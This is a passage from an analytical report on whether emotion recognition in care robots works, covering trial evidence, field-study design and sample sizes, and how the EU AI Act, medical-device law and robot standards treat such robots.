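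Larger trials usually test the whole robot. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 older adults, children and other patients. Of seven kinds of outcome, only neuropsychiatric symptoms (disturbances of mood, thinking or behaviour) improved significantly. That result was based on six trials, and removing any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. Many of the trials used PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch. Abdollahi and colleagues describe PARO as an effective companion with no perception of emotion, so a benefit from a care robot need not come from recognising feelings.

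*Streamlining Sensor Technology* describes how the European and Japanese project e-VITA built emotion detection into a virtual coach for older people. *Empowering Smart Aging* reports the project's six-month study, which assigned 240 volunteers either to use the system or to a control group. Any difference between the groups could be due to the coach's advice on exercise, nutrition and sleep, so the study cannot show whether emotion detection helped.

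None of these trials isolated the benefit of emotion detection in a care robot. A trial could do this by giving every resident the same robot, with the same face and the same set of remarks. In one group, the robot would choose its remarks based on the resident's detected emotion. In a second, it would use emotions detected in a different resident, so it would make sympathetic remarks equally often but at the wrong moments. In a third, it would ask residents how they feel. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) uses a similar design to test a different function, comparing the LOVOT robot in an active mode with the same robot in a quiet mode that responds only to touch, and with no robot.

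### A field study for one stated use

Before testing a robot in care homes, the maker has to state what it is for, for example: "The robot alerts the night nurse when a resident may be distressed, so that the nurse can visit. Homes must not use it to reduce rounds or to decide on medication." A study of this use would recruit residents from several homes, including people with dementia, Parkinson's disease and the other conditions the maker intends to cover. It would take place in the homes' own rooms, with the televisions on.

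The maker would then have to specify, before anyone sees the results, what counts as distress, how soon an alert must follow, and whose judgement decides (the resident's own or, for residents who cannot answer, an observer's). Otherwise the maker could try several definitions and publish the one that made the robot look best.

Observers also have to check the periods when the robot stays silent. If staff only visit after an alarm, nobody learns about the distress the robot missed, and it appears to miss nothing. Random checks would be inefficient because only five of the 887 unflagged turns in the worked example are distressed, so checking a tenth of them would find one about half the time. Observers would do better to stay for whole hours, including washing and dressing, and then weight the results to match an ordinary day.

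The study would compare the robot with the usual rounds and with scheduled questions, for the same residents over the same period. Staff ratings could show whether the robot adds anything to what staff already notice, and they can be collected on a large scale. For *Daily patterns and prevalence of behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, staff in six Swedish nursing homes rated twelve symptoms in 230 residents at the end of every shift, making more than a million ratings. But ratings made once a shift are too coarse to check an individual alert. The maker would report missed distress and false alarms separately for each method and each group of residents, along with the staff time spent. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies of care robots systematically report failures or how carers should step in when the system is uncertain, so this study should record both.

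Better detection may not improve residents' wellbeing. *Establishing the Foundations of Emotional Intelligence in Care Companion Robots*, a trial protocol, notes that it is unclear whether robots can reduce agitation by talking to people. The study should therefore also measure how long residents wait for comfort, whether they become less lonely or depressed, and whether they feel watched.

### How many residents it needs

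Suppose the maker expects the robot to catch 80% of distress episodes and wants to estimate this to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If every episode were independent, the number required would be

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

But episodes from the same resident are no more independent than turns from the same actor, and ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains. The usual correction, given in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, multiplies the sample by a design effect:

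design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of episodes per person and the ICC is the correlation between episodes from the same person. With 20 episodes per person and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study then needs about 713 episodes, from 36 people.

Medical researchers routinely plan for correlation within clusters. *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app meant to improve diagnosis in urgent care, enlarged its sample by a factor of 1.35 to allow for an expected 36 patients per cluster and an expected correlation of 0.01.

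Recruiting more people is more efficient than recording the same people for longer. If each person contributed five episodes, the maker would need only about 344 episodes, but from 69 people. At a correlation of 0.1, the maker would need at least 25 people, however long it recorded each one, and IEMOCAP has ten.

Results for a subgroup require a separate sample from that subgroup. Estimating results for people with Parkinson's disease to within 10 points would take about 180 episodes from nine people, but nine people could hardly represent everyone with the disease. Adding another 36 people would be much better.

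### Too slow and too intrusive?

The accuracy study need not take long, which matters because makers can object that their software will have changed before such a study ends. If a resident usually stays upset for five turns, the 20 distressed turns in 1,000 make up about four episodes. A resident who speaks 100 turns a day would then supply 20 episodes in about seven weeks. Establishing when each episode occurred would take far more work than recording it, but a company that sells thousands of robots could pay for that work.

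The objection is stronger for wellbeing. Kim and Jeon estimate the effect of care robots on depression at 0.20 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero. If emotion detection accounted for half of that effect, a trial would need about 1,570 residents in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding it, before correcting for residents who share a home. Few makers could run such a trial for every new version.

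A study is also intrusive because it adds observers and repeated questions to the lives of people who may be tired, ill or unable to consent. But much of the intrusion comes from the product itself. If seven weeks of listening in a resident's room is too intrusive for a study, letting a customer's robot listen there for years seems hard to justify.

Releasing the robot in stages answers much of the objection about time. The maker would first run the detector in a few homes, with consent, and compare its output with the criterion without anyone acting on that output. Observers would still have to help anyone they saw in distress, even if this spoiled some of the data. A detector that did reasonably well could then control the robot's tone, suggestions and questions, since errors there do little harm. Next, a few homes would receive alerts but keep their usual rounds, so that staff could find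 the distress the robot missed. Entries in care records would come later and would state what the robot observed and whether anyone had asked the resident about it.

The maker could set a limit for each stage in advance, such as a maximum number of false alarms per shift, and return to the previous stage if the robot exceeded it. After a software update, the maker could test the new version on recordings that residents had allowed it to keep, and repeat only a small part of the fieldwork if the results were similar. The large wellbeing trial could wait until the design was stable, as long as the maker did not claim in the meantime that emotion detection improves wellbeing.

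Staged release still exposes the first residents to an unproven system, and a maker could stay at the second stage indefinitely while advertising a robot that "recognises anxiety". The certificate for each stage would therefore have to list the actions the robot may take. A robot that had succeeded at sending alerts would still need a clinical trial of its use in medication decisions before it could influence them.

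## What laws and standards ask for

As of December 2026, a company can sell a care robot in the European Union without showing any authority that its emotion recognition works, provided it makes no medical claim. The strictest rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Its ban on some kinds of emotion recognition already applies, but the duties that would cover most care robots do not start until December 2027.

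### Faces, voices and words

The European Commission's *Article 3* web page defines an emotion recognition system under the EU AI Act as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The system does not have to identify the person, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show with the example of call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from their tone, pitch and volume. The draft is not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high-risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

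Inferring emotions from text alone does not seem to count as emotion recognition under the Act. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists systems that do this among the Commission's examples of what the Act's ban does not cover. The draft guidelines treat chatbot companions similarly, but these could become high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

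The Hyodol doll falls between these examples because it records a voice but its classifier receives only a transcript. Its maker could argue that the doll infers mood from words, and an authority could reply that the transcript came from processing a voice. The maker probably has the better argument, since the definition depends on the data the system uses to infer emotion. If Hyodol added vocal cues such as pitch, the doll would be much harder to keep outside the definition. The rules therefore give makers a reason to leave out vocal cues, even where they would help.

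Pain and fatigue are physical states under the Act, so software that detects only pain in a resident's face is not an emotion recognition system. The draft guidelines also exclude observing a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A robot that reports "spoke more quietly than usual today" would therefore probably fall outside the definition. One that reports "sounds cheerful" would probably fall within it, because the European Commission includes systems that find someone to be showing an angry attitude. A maker who claims to recognise only apparent emotion thus makes a more defensible claim but is still subject to the law.

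### A home for residents and a workplace for staff

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that analyses only a care home's residents almost certainly falls outside the ban, even though a care home is a workplace and a literal reading might cover everyone in it. The Commission's examples, as CMS reports them, allow a call centre to track the emotions of its customers but not its employees, and residents are in a similar position to the customers.

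If the same robot also analyses a nurse making the bed, the home is inferring a worker's emotions at work. The exception is unlikely to help, because a robot installed for the residents has no medical reason to assess the nurse. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that deployers, the organisations that use a system, need safeguards to stop it detecting workers' emotional states. In practice, the robot would have to tell voices and faces apart and discard those of staff before it looked for emotion. A manager who searched the robot's records for nurses who sounded impatient would break the ban. Fines for doing so can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

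Another ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities related to age or disability, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A robot that offered a paid upgrade whenever its user seemed lonely could violate this ban if the offers distorted her decisions and seriously harmed her. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that uses the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

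### The high-risk duties

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended for emotion recognition as high-risk. Makers may sell such systems only if they meet a set of requirements. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes uses described in promotional materials and sales statements, so a company that advertises a robot as recognising 20 emotional states could not avoid the rules by calling it a toy in the manual.

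The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor work, such as preparing files for a human decision. A distress alarm would not qualify. According to the European Commission, a system that produces a specific evaluation of a case does more than preparatory work, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as a person's health or behaviour. A system that alerts staff to a particular resident's distress appears to do both. Having a nurse check every alert does not change the classification.

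From December 2027, the maker of a high-risk robot will have to do the following, among other things:

- train and test it on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it is for, and that take account of the setting
- test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand
- reach a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose, and state that level in the instructions
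- where appropriate, report its performance for specific groups of people
- design it so that staff can understand, question and overrule its output

The duty on data closely matches premise 5, that the users and setting resemble the speakers and studio. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy. It defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", which is close to what psychologists call validity for a use. Under this definition, high accuracy on actors shows good performance only for a system intended to recognize actors' emotions.

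A care home that uses an emotion recognition system has a separate duty to inform the residents exposed to it. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU did not postpone it. The duty falls on deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A daughter who buys a robot for her mother therefore seems to have no duty under the Act to tell her mother that the robot assesses her mood.

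### Dates and assessors

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
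| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Robots already on the market are also exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a model in November 2027, for example, can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. Only systems intended for public authorities, perhaps including robots for council-run homes, must comply by a fixed date, in 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the emotion recogniser counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker that discovers its robot misreads older faces has a reason not to fix the fault.

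For most uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, makers check their own compliance. The rules are stricter for biometric uses, which include emotion recognition. Under Article 43, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, makers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* summarises. This independent assessor, approved by a national authority, can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the maker's are inadequate.

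European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by then. If the high-risk rules applied today, every maker of an emotion-recognising robot would therefore need a notified body to certify its robots. More standards may exist by December 2027, and makers who follow them could certify their own robots. A certificate's value as evidence about emotion recognition would then depend largely on what those standards require for accuracy.

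### When the robot becomes a medical device

In the EU and the United States, whether a robot is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. EU medical device law covers products, including software, intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A robot sold to screen for depression or monitor agitation in people with dementia is probably a medical device, while one sold to keep people company and brighten their mood normally is not. Hyodol's depression model would probably count as a medical device if the company built it into the doll and advertised it for depression screening.

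If a care robot counts as a medical device, its maker needs clinical evidence that it performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This evidence can come from a trial of the device or, under strict conditions, from data on an equivalent device, but a test on recordings of actors provides neither. Under the EU's medical-device regulation as adopted in 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment must also be assessed by a notified body. The European Union has confirmed that a robot covered by both this regulation and the AI Act follows the medical-device procedure, which then includes the AI Act's requirements.

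In the United States, the FDA regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It generally does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that promote only general wellbeing, so a robot that "helps you relax" can usually avoid them. The evidence the FDA requires for a regulated device depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar one is already on the market. Many devices are allowed onto the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. Outside medicine, consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, so advertising an unsupported accuracy figure is a legal risk, but no official checks the figure before sale.

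Medical-device law can therefore require better evidence than the AI Act, but only for the medical claim. A maker could show that its robot detects depression without testing whether it can tell sadness from fear. A maker that makes a vaguer claim, such as "understands your mood", may not need clinical evidence at all.

### Robot standards and rules in East Asia

A care robot can carry the CE mark, its maker's declaration that it meets the applicable EU rules, without any test of emotion recognition. The mark may relate only to things like moving parts, electrical safety and radio interference. The best-known safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482. DIN's *Robotics* (2024) lists the 2014 edition as "Safety requirements for personal care robots". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes its replacement, which covers service robots more broadly, as a final draft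 that deals with physical contact between people and robots and excludes medical applications. ISO's summary doesn't mention emotion. A robot that follows the standard should be less likely to knock a resident over but could still mistake her pain for anger.

The EU's machinery rules will also eventually include requirements for AI that serves as a safety component, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available. Under the amended AI Act, AI used only for assistance or convenience does not count as a safety component, so a mood display would probably be exempt. A distress alarm that staff rely on to prevent suicide might not be.

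IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is the closest to the subject. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using "emulated empathy" systems, which detect, respond to or simulate people's emotional states. It does not set a pass mark for recognising emotions. A maker could use it to plan consent and limits on use, but would still need evidence that the recogniser works.

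South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI, which would apply to a doll that converses using ChatGPT. It imposes further duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, but sets no specific accuracy test for emotion recognition. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when users show extreme emotions. It would make emotion recognition a legal duty without establishing that providers can do it reliably.

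### A submission of 80% on IEMOCAP

Suppose a maker wants to sell a robot to German care homes after December 2027. The robot listens to residents and alerts staff when a resident is distressed. As evidence, the maker submits a weighted accuracy of 80% on the usual four classes of IEMOCAP. The maker has not fully applied harmonised standards, so a notified body must assess the robot.

The notified body first has to work out what the accuracy figure implies about detecting distress, which is not one of the four classes. If the maker counts "sad" and "angry" as distress, 2,187 of the 5,531 clips qualify. An accuracy of 80% means about 1,106 errors, but the figure does not show which clips were mislabelled. The system could have caught as little as 49% of the distress, if every error was a sad or angry clip labelled neutral or happy, or all of it, if every error was a confusion between neutral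 and happy. Its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 33%, depending on how many of the 3,344 neutral and happy clips it labelled sad or angry. So even for the actors, the figure does not give the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, which matter most for an alarm.

| Requirement | What the 80% contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| State the accuracy and how it was measured | a number and a measure | the rates for distress |
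| Use representative data | nothing | older and ill residents speaking German |
| Reach accuracy appropriate to the purpose | weak evidence | results from care homes |
| Report performance for specific groups | nothing | results for residents with dementia, for example |
| Set thresholds in advance | nothing | limits on missed distress and false alarms |
| Allow human oversight | nothing | how staff check and overrule alerts |
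| Provide clinical evidence, if the claim is medical | nothing | clinical data on the robot |

The figure does not fully meet any of these requirements. It comes closest to the first, since the maker can print "80% weighted accuracy" in the instructions. A competent notified body should reject it as proof of appropriate accuracy and ask for tests on residents. But the Act leaves "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" to judgement, so a lenient assessor might accept much weaker evidence, such as recordings of thirty healthy pensioners, instead of a field study.

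None of these rules specifies whether the correct answer for a recording is what the resident felt or what observers perceived. They also set no maximum number of false alarms per shift and no minimum number of people in the test. The AI Act does not require the maker to show that emotion detection benefits residents or works better than asking them how they feel. Medical-device law comes closer because it requires benefits to outweigh risks. Future harmonised standards could settle some of these points, especially the size and composition of the test.

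The maker could legally collect the missing evidence, because the Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, under a plan and with safeguards. However, it defines informed consent as the subject's own voluntary expression of willingness, and the definition does not mention a representative. Read literally, this would exclude residents whose dementia prevents them from consenting, although they are among the people for whom the maker most needs results. EU medical-device law lets a legal representative consent to a clinical investigation under strict conditions, so a medical robot may be easier to test on these residents than a companion robot.

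### Lighter rules or a ban

Industry's first argument for lighter rules is that makers face uncertainty because they cannot follow standards that do not exist yet. The European Union accepts that delays to the standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties but said it would not reduce the level of protection.

Makers can also point to the cost. Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is about €3 per robot for a company with 13,361 orders, as UBTECH reported for its U1 series. The same figure would be roughly the whole value of the sale for a firm that sells 35 robots at 10,000 yuan each, as in the Guangxi purchase. The estimate probably does not include a field study with observers, so a small maker could pay much more.

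The high-risk category also depends little on what a robot does with the emotions it infers. The European Commission includes a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood and shows it only to the wearer. By the same logic, a robot that uses a resident's tone of voice only to choose songs would be in the same category as one that sends alerts to a night nurse. Lawmakers could address this by requiring less evidence for mild actions, such as choosing songs, and forbidding makers to add alerts later without a new assessment.

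Critics who want a ban can quote *Recital 44* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which says there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and cites their limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Campaigners ask why the EU should permit a technology that it describes this way. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on AI that infers emotions, except for specific health and research uses, such as with patients for whom emotion recognition is important. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

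The critics can also argue that the Act is inconsistent, because it protects a nurse from the robot's emotion recognition but allows the care home to use it on a resident. The EU justified the workplace ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and workers. A resident with dementia depends on the home at least as much as a nurse does, and she cannot leave each day as the nurse can.

A defender of the current law can reply that an employer could use a nurse's moods to discipline her, whereas monitoring a resident is meant to help her. This justifies treating them differently only if the monitoring does help, which no trial of emotion detection in care robots has yet shown. But a complete ban would prevent makers from finding out, and it would rule out low-risk uses such as softening the robot's voice. The exception that the data protection authorities proposed is more plausible,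 since it would allow supervised studies and health uses supported by evidence.

The lack of standards is a weak reason to postpone all requirements on makers. A rule could already require any maker who advertises an accuracy figure to publish the test set, the speakers' ages and languages, and the results for each emotion. Makers who tested their robots properly already have this information, so publishing it would take very little work.
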